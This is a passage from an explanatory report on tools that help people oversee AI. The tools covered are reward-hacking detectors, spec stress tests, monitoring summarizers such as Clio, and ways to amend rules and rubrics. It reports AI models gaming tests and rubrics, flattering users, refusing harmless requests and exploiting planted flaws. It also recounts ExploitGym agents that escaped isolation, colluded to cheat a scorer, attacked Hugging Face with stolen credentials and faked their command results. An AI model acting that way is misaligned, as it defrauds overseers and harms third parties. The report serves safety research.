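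### Working backwards from a trained model

Sometimes the overseer has no access to the reward and only has the trained model and the version from before training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, show how to estimate from these two what the training in effect rewarded. Under the usual theory of this kind of training, outputs with a higher reward become exponentially more likely. Turning this round gives

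$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi_E$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained and earlier models give to output $y$, $\beta$ measures how strongly training held the model to its earlier behaviour, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If the trained model gives an answer full of caveats three times as often as before, that answer's reward is $\beta \log 3 \approx 1.1\beta$ higher than the reward of an answer whose frequency has not changed.

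Calculating $c(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer. IR³ avoids this by training a network to pick the trained model's answer out of a set that also contains four answers from the earlier model. The constant cancels, and the network's score serves as the reconstructed reward. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features of which only a few are active at once, then splits the score into a sum of contributions from those features. The method also needs examples of hacked outputs. It flags a feature if, on those examples, the feature's contribution raises the reward and is more than two standard deviations above its normal level.

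When Beigi and colleagues knew the true reward, the reconstructed reward ranked answers similarly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. They then tested detection on three preselected kinds of hacking, including padded answers and refusals of harmless requests. IR³ ranked a hacked output as more suspicious than a normal one 86–91% of the time, compared with 58–79% for the proxy's own score and simple rules such as length. For padding, it found 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like filler. These details are more useful to someone drafting an amendment than knowing only that answers are too long. After further training that penalized the flagged features, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%.

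IR³'s main weakness is that it needs labelled examples. Beigi and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100 to 500 outputs, and acknowledge that collecting them requires some idea of what the hacking looks like. IR³ is therefore mostly useful for diagnosing hacking that someone already suspects. It could probably have identified OpenAI's goblin reward, but only after somebody had decided to collect outputs that mentioned goblins.

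Even a perfect reconstruction of the reward would not reveal an attribute that the reward ignores, because the weight on that attribute is zero. But the method already collects answers from before and after training, and an ignored attribute that optimization has been eroding should be rarer in the later answers. Listing the attributes that have become rarer may be a better way to find ignored ones than reconstructing the reward.

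### Training one model to find exploits and another to spot them

Largely the same researchers tried to avoid using labelled exploits. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues started from a fixed reward model and trained two systems against each other. The Hacker, a language model, learns to write answers that get high scores and escape detection. The Auditor, a small network, learns to use the reward model's internal activity to tell the Hacker's exploits from answers that people preferred.

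A high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good, so the method treats an answer as an exploit only if it meets two conditions. It must score higher than the answer people preferred, and in the reward model's internal activity, it must differ from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. The Auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. In later training, the developer multiplies the reward by a power of this probability, so suspected exploits receive almost no reward.

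All three test problems were familiar: sycophancy, padding and gaming the tests in coding tasks. On one model, Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the sycophancy rate to 67.6%, but training with the Auditor kept it at 36.4%, close to the 34.1% before reinforcement learning. Test gaming fell from 56.9% to 18.4%.

The best indication of how an Auditor would handle an unfamiliar flaw is how well it detects a kind it was not trained on. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on padding, or the reverse, ranked the exploit as more suspicious 75–77% of the time. When either of these was paired with test gaming, the figure was only 55–62%, where guessing would give 50%. An Auditor may therefore recognize a new flaw that resembles one it trained on but do little better than guessing on other new flaws.

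The method also depends on the quality of the preference data. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss failures that match the preferences people expressed, or that come from faults in those preferences. If raters never saw community well-being at stake when they compared answers, the Auditor can rate an output that damages it as genuine. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model as its own adversary to expose its weaknesses. Nobody has to list attributes first, but the search still depends on the reward model being examined.

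### Looking for conflicts in written rules

A written specification has no scores to compare. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) instead looked for requests that make its principles conflict. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, a much more detailed list than any specification contains, and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three language models then wrote requests for which no answer could fully satisfy both values, along with versions in which the user strongly favours one. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting claiming that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

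Twelve models from four companies answered the scenarios. A language model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value, and Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of these ratings across models. The idea is that an unclear rule leads to inconsistent feedback in training, so models interpret the rule differently. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement.

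To see whether disagreement pointed to real gaps, the researchers checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged the answers, and the majority verdict counted. All five answers broke the spec, or left it unclear whether they did, in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. If five quite different answers all fail, probably no answer could pass. One conflict concerned requests for risky information with a plausible research use, where helping breaks the safety rules and refusing breaks the instruction to "assume best intentions". The researchers had not planted these conflicts, so nobody knows what share of the spec's gaps the search found.

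In the other 90% of high-disagreement scenarios, at least one model's answer passed, but some of these scenarios still reveal an omission in the spec. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, all five models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items. Some then suggested legal ways to stay safe, while others offered nothing. All five answers passed because the spec did not distinguish a helpful refusal from a bare one. Seeing the answers side by side makes the neglected attribute easy to name.

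The count of gaps depends heavily on the judges. Their agreement was only 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and one judge objected to 48.1% of answers while another objected to 35.5%. If one judge's objection is enough to count an answer as a failure, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as a further sign of unclear wording. That seems right in many cases, but an overseer still has no firm count of the gaps.

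Models can also agree on a response that conflicts with the spec. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the spec's rule about presenting any point of view. People would have to decide whether the rule or the refusal is wrong, but a search that looked only for disagreement would have missed the case. The list of values also limits the search, which cannot pair a value that no Claude model had expressed.

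### Critics of single outputs

A critic is a model that reads an output and lists its flaws. OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, was an early example that criticized code. Its developers used bugs that people had inserted on purpose, so they knew what it should find, as well as naturally occurring bugs. When they made it list more problems, it caught more real bugs but also invented more. People working with the critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic did alone.

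More recent evidence comes partly from the Adversarial Reward Auditing experiments, where GPT-4 judged 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits from their text alone. The reward model had given both groups similarly high scores, at 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4 gave them averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor, which had access to the reward model's internal activity, separated them further, at 0.89 and 0.21. A general-purpose critic can therefore detect much of what a reward model's score misses, at least for familiar exploits. Better models should detect more, as Anthropic's retest of the Claude Code bug suggested.

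Critics cannot detect many of the harms in this report from a single output, and better models will not change that. A single goblin metaphor is not an error, and a single video that slightly crowds out other kinds of content does no measurable damage to a community. A critic has to see many outputs together, or earlier ones for comparison, to notice that an attribute is being neglected.

### What false flags cost

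Even an accurate detector produces mostly false flags when the thing it looks for is rare. If a share $p$ of outputs are exploits, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the genuine outputs, then the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

For test gaming, the Auditor missed 5.2% of exploits and wrongly flagged 5.6% of genuine answers, so $t = 0.948$ and $f = 0.056$. These rates give the following results for 10,000 outputs.

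| Share of outputs that are exploits | Exploits flagged | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 559 | 2% |
| 1% | 95 | 554 | 15% |
| 10% | 948 | 504 | 65% |
| 42% | 3,982 | 325 | 92% |

The 42% in the bottom row is the share of outputs that had drifted into the Auditor's suspect region as training on the coding task went on. At that point nearly all the flags are correct, but anyone looking at the outputs would also have noticed the problem. An overseer who wants to catch it early has to do so at the rates in the top rows. With exploits at 1% and five minutes to check each flag, a reviewer would spend 54 hours checking 649 flags, of which 95 are real. That is about a week and a half of work, which reduces the time the assistant was supposed to save.

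These error rates are probably optimistic. On a broader test, the Auditor ranked an exploit as more suspicious than a genuine answer only 82% of the time on average. Error rates this small would require a higher percentage on the same examples, so they must come from an easier set.

Flagging attributes takes less human time than flagging outputs, because a machine can test one attribute on thousands of pairs before a person sees it. Suppose an assistant proposes 200 attributes, of which 10 are real flaws. If it tests each at the usual 5% level, about 9.5 of the other 190 will pass by chance, so roughly half of the flags will be false even if it catches all 10 flaws. Wang and colleagues, like Arcuschin and colleagues, therefore divide the threshold by the number of attributes they test. In this example, that cuts the expected number of false flags to about 0.05. With the stricter threshold,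 however, weak but real flaws also fail the test unless the assistant runs many more comparisons.

No statistical test can determine whether a real effect is bad. Wang and colleagues confirmed 10 biases, including a preference for answers that suggest talking to a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing the user distress. The judge disliked the suggestion, and the bias held up when the researchers checked it manually, but many people would want the suggestion in the answer. If a team amended the objective to penalize it because it was flagged, they would damage something people care about. Reviewers should spend most of their time deciding whether real effects are bad, since the machine can handle most of the rest.

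### Attributes nobody has thought of

Much of the evidence above concerns attributes that researchers already knew to look for, such as length, sycophancy and test gaming. For these, the assistant helps by testing a long list quickly and repeating the tests whenever the reward changes. This is useful because Fein and colleagues still found the known problems in strong reward models.

There is less evidence for attributes that nobody had listed. It consists mainly of the triple spaces, a few other biases of one reward model, the factors that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring, loans and admissions, and the conflicts in OpenAI's spec. These are real discoveries, but each was easy to recognize once it was pointed out. For example, nobody needs persuading that triple spaces are bad. None of the searches has found something that people care about but had never put into words. It is unclear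 how one could, because a language model decides what counts as undesirable, and it may have the same blind spot.

Recall on such attributes is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested their search on biases they had injected themselves, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model for testing audits more generally. Following an earlier model that four human teams had investigated, they trained it to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it does so. Planted flaws let researchers compare tools. But researchers have to think of a flaw before they can plant it, so recall on planted flaws probably overstates recall on flaws nobody has thought of.

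Overseers could roughly estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by running two independent searches and comparing the results, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose one search finds 10 flaws and another finds 8, with 4 in common. The second search found 40% of the first search's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, its 8 finds suggest a total of about 20. The two searches together found 14, which leaves about 6. If both searches rely on similar models, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the true number will be higher than this estimate.

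Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to flag in advance, because each contrast described here compares one pair of texts or decisions. A rewriting model can't show how a community would differ after a year of different recommendations. For an attribute like well-being, the first sign of a problem may still be many complaints that each describe a small part of it.

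## Summarizing harms for the people who decide

Suppose the recommender's users send in a million complaints and comments over a year, and some mention that a group they used to enjoy has gone quiet. At one minute per message, one person would need about eight working years to read them all. An overseer could instead read a language model's summary of the messages. This could help the overseer notice harms much faster, but they can only act on harms that are still visible in the summary.

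### How Clio groups conversations

One of the best-documented systems of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Simple programs record other features, such as the number of turns.
2. An embedding model converts the answers to one question into lists of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into a chosen number of clusters.
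3. A language model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The model groups the clusters under broader headings, and then groups those headings again.
5. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can sort the clusters by features such as size, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused.

In one chat from a public collection, a user asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio recorded this as a request for a social media caption, put it in a cluster of caption requests on various topics, and filed that cluster under digital marketing.

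Grouping conversations can expose harms that no single conversation contains. Clio showed a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, found they were coordinated, and removed them. Clio is also cheap to run, at an estimated $48.81 per 100,000 conversations in 2024.

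### Summarizing what agents do

An agent can produce much longer records than a chat, and each session may look innocent on its own. An agent that clicks a button on a website could be testing the site or working for a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic deals with this when Claude operates a desktop computer.

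A model first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), into a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened as a result. Hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and a model writes a report on the overall pattern. The report analyses potential harms, assigns a harm tier and cites representative interactions. Staff review the most worrying reports. The model's instructions describe known harms, but it must also flag anything else clearly harmful. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions did not mention.

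Anthropic's staff checked both systems:

| System | What they checked | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Summaries of conversations | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as possibly harmful | 96% accurate |
| Clio | Cluster titles | 183 clusters of real conversations | 99% accurate for ordinary conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
| Clio | Recovery of known topics | 19,476 synthetic ordinary chats | 94% accurate |
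| Clio | Recovery of known topics | 19,488 synthetic chats on worrying topics | 84% accurate |
| Hierarchical summarization | Summaries of interactions | Real computer use and staff's simulated attacks | 96% accurate enough, 98% complete enough |

The summaries seem to keep the main points of a typical record, and newer models probably write better ones. "Enough" in the last row allows for minor faults. Sumers and colleagues give no comparable figure for the reports on a user's overall activity, which are harder to check.

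The tests are weak evidence about rare harms. The synthetic chats covered only 20 ordinary topics and 18 worrying ones, so an average topic made up at least 5% of the data. Tamkin and colleagues themselves write that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

### Where a harm can disappear

Consider a million conversations with a general-purpose assistant. In 40 of them, the user mentions having given up a prescribed medicine because the assistant made it sound unnecessary. The overseer's report lists only clusters that contain more than 0.1% of the records, or more than 1,000 conversations. With some plausible made-up numbers, the harm could disappear as follows:

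| Stage | What happens to the 40 records |
|---|---|
| Extraction | The model mentions the medicine in 30 summaries and leaves it out of 10. |
| Clustering | All 40 land in a cluster of 6,000 conversations about healthy meals. |
| Naming | The model reads 50 of the 6,000 summaries and titles the cluster "Plan healthy meals". |
| Ranking | The cluster passes the 0.1% rule, and the overseer sees a popular and harmless topic. |

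Extraction can miss a harm that has little to do with the question the model is answering. If the model is asked what task the user wants done, "plan low-salt meals" is a correct answer, but it leaves out the medicine. Clio's reviewers found that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes omitted some of the user's requests. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, which helps catch misuse, but the users in the meal-planning example asked for nothing harmful.

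Omission is a common failure in other kinds of summary too. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written summaries of medical charts, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 unsupported statements. The gap was narrower in an evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits, where 47% contained omissions and 42% contained unsupported statements. In *ARC* (2025), missing facts outnumbered factual errors for every model, across two collections of long documents. Omissions are also harder to catch than unsupported statements, because a missing fact leaves the reader with nothing to look up.

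In the example, the 30 summaries that mention the medicine make up 0.5% of their cluster, so a sample of 50 has only a 22% chance of including any of them, and one mention in 50 would hardly change the title. When Clio's titles for flagged conversations were inaccurate, it was most often because they described the type of harm too generically.

Even if better clustering put the 40 records in their own cluster, it would contain only 0.004% of the total and would have to be more than 25 times as large to enter the report. Clio also normally discards small clusters to protect privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of a cluster with fewer than 50 conversations, though Anthropic turns this filter off for safety investigations. An overseer could lower the reporting threshold to 40 records, but the report might then list up to 25,000 clusters instead of fewer than 1,000.

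Models can also underrepresent less common views when nobody has set a threshold. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions and asked participants whether they held a minority view. Every model's summaries represented the minority opinions less well than the other opinions. The order of the input may also matter. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that models do not attend equally to all parts of a long input, so a summary can give a speaker in a debate less space because of when they spoke. An overseer could easily test for this by shuffling the complaints and summarizing them again.

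Even if a harm reaches the report, the wording can distort it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), summaries by 6 of 10 models were significantly more likely than the original texts to contain generalized conclusions. Summaries by the Claude models and GPT-3.5 Turbo were not. Generalized conclusions were 76% less likely at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. At 0, a model picks its most probable words. These models are now old, so newer ones may have different rates. In the medicine example, "some users on blood pressure tablets" could become "users", and the overseer might respond with a rule against all dietary advice.

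Summaries can also leave out people's doubts. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing transcripts of Japanese videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal hedges increased by a smaller amount or did not change significantly. Complaints probably contain many conversational hedges. If a summary changes "I think it maybe started after the update" to "it started after the update", a team may spend days investigating the wrong change.

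### Reading the logs of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit a specified weakness in software. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

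Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their methods. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all. OpenAI eventually let the researchers process 400 million tokens a minute, fast enough for a model, in principle, to read that much text in under four minutes.

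The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Each of the twelve searches over the transcripts covered one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, consulted parts of the transcripts, and wrote its conclusions. The whole investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

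The investigators had no time to absorb much of the analysis on large joint projects or team structures, or the final round's results on evading security checks. For these searches, the bottleneck had moved from reading the transcripts to reading the analysis.

The analysis also contained errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent that the investigators had review the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. About 5% of the agents in the attack had themselves run on GPT-5.6 Sol. The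 investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule out deliberate deception.

An early search for deception missed that agents had learned to fake the recorded results of their own commands. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work and ran a new search for tampering, which led to at least 96 transcripts with faked results. The new search still missed some cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board.

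METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI. An overseer who has to act within a week would probably find a flawed account of 1,300 transcripts more useful than a careful reading of one.

### Recovering what a summary leaves out

Reviewers can check the claims in a summary if each one links to its source records. At Anthropic, reviewers who thought a report indicated misuse read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues say the reports proved highly reliable. METR's investigators found checking much harder, because short excerpts were difficult to interpret without a lot of context. Links are useful only to people with permission to open the records, and Anthropic limits this to a small number of staff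 for Clio's safety investigations. Reviewers who only follow links will also miss any records the summary left out.

Random samples can reveal such gaps. OpenAI first gave METR's investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only 3 of these to an author in the transcripts, showing that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then supplied a much larger set, which an analysis agent used to trace 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had written them.

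Samples work much less well for rare harms. In the medicine example, 1,000 random conversations have a 4% chance of including at least one of the 40 cases. A reviewer would have to read about 72,000 for a 95% chance. Choosing the sample more carefully helps with common views but probably not with these cases. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) reports that summaries overemphasized majority views less when the model received a selection of opinions that was balanced across topics and matched the overall distribution. But such a selection can only balance features that someone has already extracted. And 1,000 conversations that matched the overall distribution would contain an average of 0.04 medicine cases.

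A second model can look for omissions directly. Lin and colleagues used records of 5,000 hospital admissions to train a model that predicts which sentences from a patient's notes a clinician would reflect in a summary. For a new patient, the model picks the 100 most important sentences, and a language model checks which of them the AI-written summary fails to cover. Two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidate omissions in each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had found them. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. Each check cost 3 to 13 cents on average. But because the model learned from what clinicians had written, a similar tool for overseers would probably miss an attribute that nobody had thought to record. Few overseers have thousands of human-written summaries to train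 such a tool on.

For rare and severe harms, an overseer could weight records by importance. METR's investigators did this for the message board. They scored each message from 1 to 5 by how much it changed what its readers did, then squared the score. At the height of the attack, roughly 60% of all messages concerned Hugging Face, but 90% of those rated very important did. With squared scores, though, 40 medicine cases at the highest rating would count only as much as 1,000 trivial complaints, so someone would have to choose much steeper weights.

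Reporting severe cases separately avoids this comparison. Suppose a model reads every conversation, catches 36 of the 40 medicine cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000. At five minutes each, a reviewer would need 86 hours to check all the flagged conversations. If a stronger model rereads them first, keeping 90% of the real cases and discarding 90% of the false alarms, the reviewer needs only 11 hours to check the remaining 32 or so real cases and 100 false alarms. Clustering also becomes useful, because the medicine cases now make up about a quarter of the conversations instead of 0.004%.

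Anthropic used a similar sequence before the 2024 US elections. Claude picked out conversations about politics and voting, Clio clustered only those, and staff investigated suspicious clusters and removed some accounts. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many harmful conversations this process missed. In a separate test on 200 conversations, Claude's and people's ratings of how concerning each one was had a correlation of 0.84. This is encouraging, but a separate list of severe cases still depends on the model recognizing which cases are severe. For example, a filter for distress could easily miss someone who has stopped taking blood pressure tablets and feels fine.

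## Drafting amendments to rules and reward criteria

Once the overseer has confirmed the 40 medicine cases, somebody has to write a change to the objective that stops the chatbot from making prescribed drugs sound unnecessary, without worsening its ordinary advice about food. The form of the change depends on the kind of objective.

| Kind of objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A response must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. | A response must "not promote or condone" them. |
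| Rubric | The answer names Paris as the capital of France. | The answer names Paris and puts it on the right continent. |
| Reward function | A judge model's yes or no sets the credit for each rubric item. | The lowest of three ratings sets the credit. |

In rubric-based training, a judge model checks a response against each rubric item, and the reward is the share of items that the response meets. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that names Paris correctly but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name gives this answer full marks. If the name were the only item, adding one for the location would cut the score from 1 to 0.5. An omitted criterion like this calls for a new item. The paper distinguishes it from an underspecified criterion, which covers the right quality so loosely that bad answers still pass. An underspecified criterion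 needs better wording.

Amending the reward function leaves the items alone and changes how they turn into a score. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, describe a patient who has had a stent fitted and asks how often to have checkups, and whether that varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge gives it credit for asking. Under Fan and Yoon's amendment, the judge gives item $k$ three ratings between 0 and 1, and the credit is the lowest of them:

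$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{sat}}, u_k^{\text{cov}}, u_k^{\text{sup}})$$

The ratings measure whether the response satisfies the item, whether it contains the required information or action at all (coverage), and whether the evidence supports it. If the judge rates satisfaction at 0.9 but coverage at 0, the response gets no credit. An amendment of this kind applies to every item in every rubric, so any mistake in it affects them all.

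### OpenAI's moderation loop and its successors

OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early procedure in which experts could use a model to improve a policy on what users may post. The experts label a small number of examples by hand (the "golden set"). GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for the ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text. They repeat this until they are satisfied with the policy. The experts still write the amendments, and the model helps them find where the wording doesn't convey what they meant.

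OpenAI bases its claim that AI can cut the time for policy changes from months to hours on this loop, but the post gives no timings. The claim is plausible for the labelling, since a model can relabel a small set in minutes, while human moderators need time to absorb a new policy. But the loop starts only after someone has noticed a problem and written a policy. If experts disagree about what the policy should be, clarifying its text can't settle that. A golden set also contains only cases that the experts thought of.

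Some moderation systems now apply a new policy without training a classifier on it. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes systems that put the policy text directly into a language model's prompt, sometimes with examples of acceptable and unacceptable posts. Skipping retraining removes most of the delay in putting an amendment into force. Human moderators work alongside the model and oversee it.

When a model applies a written policy, every word of the policy can affect every decision. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in wording can alter decisions about content that has not changed. A sentence meant to stop one kind of abuse might therefore lead the model to remove unrelated posts. *Case as Judge* instead keeps past decisions as precedents and decides on a new post by a vote among the labels of the most similar ones. Moderators amend the policy by relabelling precedents.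 They can see exactly which cases they have changed, but users no longer have a general rule to read.

Models have also started to revise the rules themselves. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a GPT model revised guidelines for labelling mentions of diseases by comparing the labels they produced with correct ones. Over four rounds on ten documents, the revisions resolved the discrepancies they targeted but could also introduce new false positives. Ten documents are too few to say how often this happens, but because a revision can fix some cases and break others, the set of examples has to grow along with the policy. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) studied a tool built around this idea. Participants started with three examples and refined a policy meant to allow criticism but block personal attacks, slurs and serious unverified allegations.

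### Models that repair their own specification

Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, hands the drafting to the same model that is pursuing the objective. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a task under a flawed specification.
2. It critiques its own answer, still using the flawed specification.
3. It rewrites the specification, with the task, the answer and the critique in view.
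4. It answers the task again under the new version.

The idea is that a model that has just exploited a flaw in the specification and then explained why its answer deserves a high score has all the evidence it needs to identify the flaw.

In the creative writing experiment, five models wrote pieces such as a film review under a style rubric with a planted flaw. On average, 59% of their first answers exploited the flaw, compared with 3.2% after they had rewritten the rubric. Simply telling the models not to game the rubric left the rate at about 42%. A judge model using the original, unflawed rubric rated the final answers at least as good as the first ones. In a coding experiment with two agents and eight tasks each, the rate of exploitation fell from 69% to zero.

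These effects are large, but they depend on how Gallego planted the flaws. In the writing tasks, he added a block of fake metadata to the rubric, with a line of code for giving the maximum score to any text containing a particular word, such as "exorbitant", and a note saying the code was internal and not for release. In the coding tasks, he added a block marked as private information, which said that a benchmark was measuring whether the agent ended every text with a question or, in some versions, with two exclamation marks.

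A model could remove such a block without understanding that it was a flaw. For the writing tasks, the prompt at step 3 asked for a version of the rubric "for further usage with other LLMs", and leaving out a note marked "do not release" is the obvious way to comply. But at least one agent did recognize the problem. Claude Code added two exclamation marks to a description of a Pokémon, then wrote in its critique that it had fallen into a trap. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking for a clean version of the rubric without the first answer and the critique, but Gallego does not report this comparison.

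The larger limitation is that every planted flaw was an addition to the specification, so the model could repair it by deleting a few unrelated lines. When an objective neglects an attribute, the model has to work out what is missing. Gallego acknowledges that real flaws are often subtler than the ones he tested. His results are good evidence that models can remove text that doesn't belong in a specification, but weak evidence that they can fill in what was left out.

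### Rewriting rules until different readings agree

When a law is vague, agencies often write more precise regulations, and legislatures sometimes amend it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) built an automated version of this process. They converted Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 56 rules and tested whether different ways of reading a rule led to different verdicts on the same response.

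The readings came from twelve strategies that courts use. A narrow reading, for example, sticks to the ordinary meaning of the words, while a broad one asks what the rule is for. One model applied each strategy in turn and decided whether a response complied. If a share $p$ of the twelve verdicts are "yes", the disagreement is the entropy

$$D = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 when one dissents and 1 when they split evenly.

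He and colleagues then took the five rules with the most disagreement and tried two ways of redrafting them. In the simpler one, they gave a small language model a rule and three conversations on which readings of the rule had differed. The model wrote ten revisions, they kept the one with the least average disagreement, and they repeated this for up to ten rounds. The other method used reinforcement learning to train the drafting model. The reward was weighted 80% on agreement and 20% on character-level similarity to the original text.

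On 5,000 conversations not used in drafting, the best revisions reduced average disagreement on each of the five rules from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. For the rule about torture and slavery, it fell from 0.265 to 0.027, as it would if the share of conversations with one dissenting reading had fallen from 64% to 6.5%.

That rule, which appears in the table above, also shows that disagreement can fall because a rule has become weaker, which the measure doesn't detect. Most conversations have nothing to do with torture. On a narrow reading, a soup recipe does not "discourage and oppose" torture, and on a broad one it may, but nobody would claim that the recipe promotes torture. The new wording probably removes disagreement by requiring less, just as a rule that no response could break would produce no disagreement at all. For example, if a user praises slavery and the model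 changes the subject, the response breaks the old rule and satisfies the new one.

Seven people compared the original rules with the revisions, and a majority judged that this revision mostly preserved the meaning. They may have thought the difference unimportant, or missed it because the two sentences look so similar. The penalty for changing the text would not have caught it either, because it depends on how many characters change. For example, adding "not" to a rule reverses its meaning but adds only a small penalty.

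He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rulemaker intended. In their theory, they look for the wording that minimizes disagreement on the most contested case, but in their experiments they minimize average disagreement over a set of cases. The experimental method can therefore select a draft that is clear about ordinary conversations but ambiguous about a rare, very important one.

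### New rubric items during training

The fastest revisions happen during a training run. A rubric written in advance mostly describes good answers, and no one can foresee every bad behavior that training will produce. One example is self-praise, where a model writes that the advice below is the most relevant and a judge model scores the answer higher for it.

In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts new rubric items during training. For each prompt, it compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current version of the model being trained and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into weighted items. After it removes duplicates, about eight new items remain, and these count toward the reward in the next update.

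For instance, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn the nine points, but one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Comparing the answers makes it easy to write a rubric item that rewards the useful fact and another that penalizes the irrelevant one.

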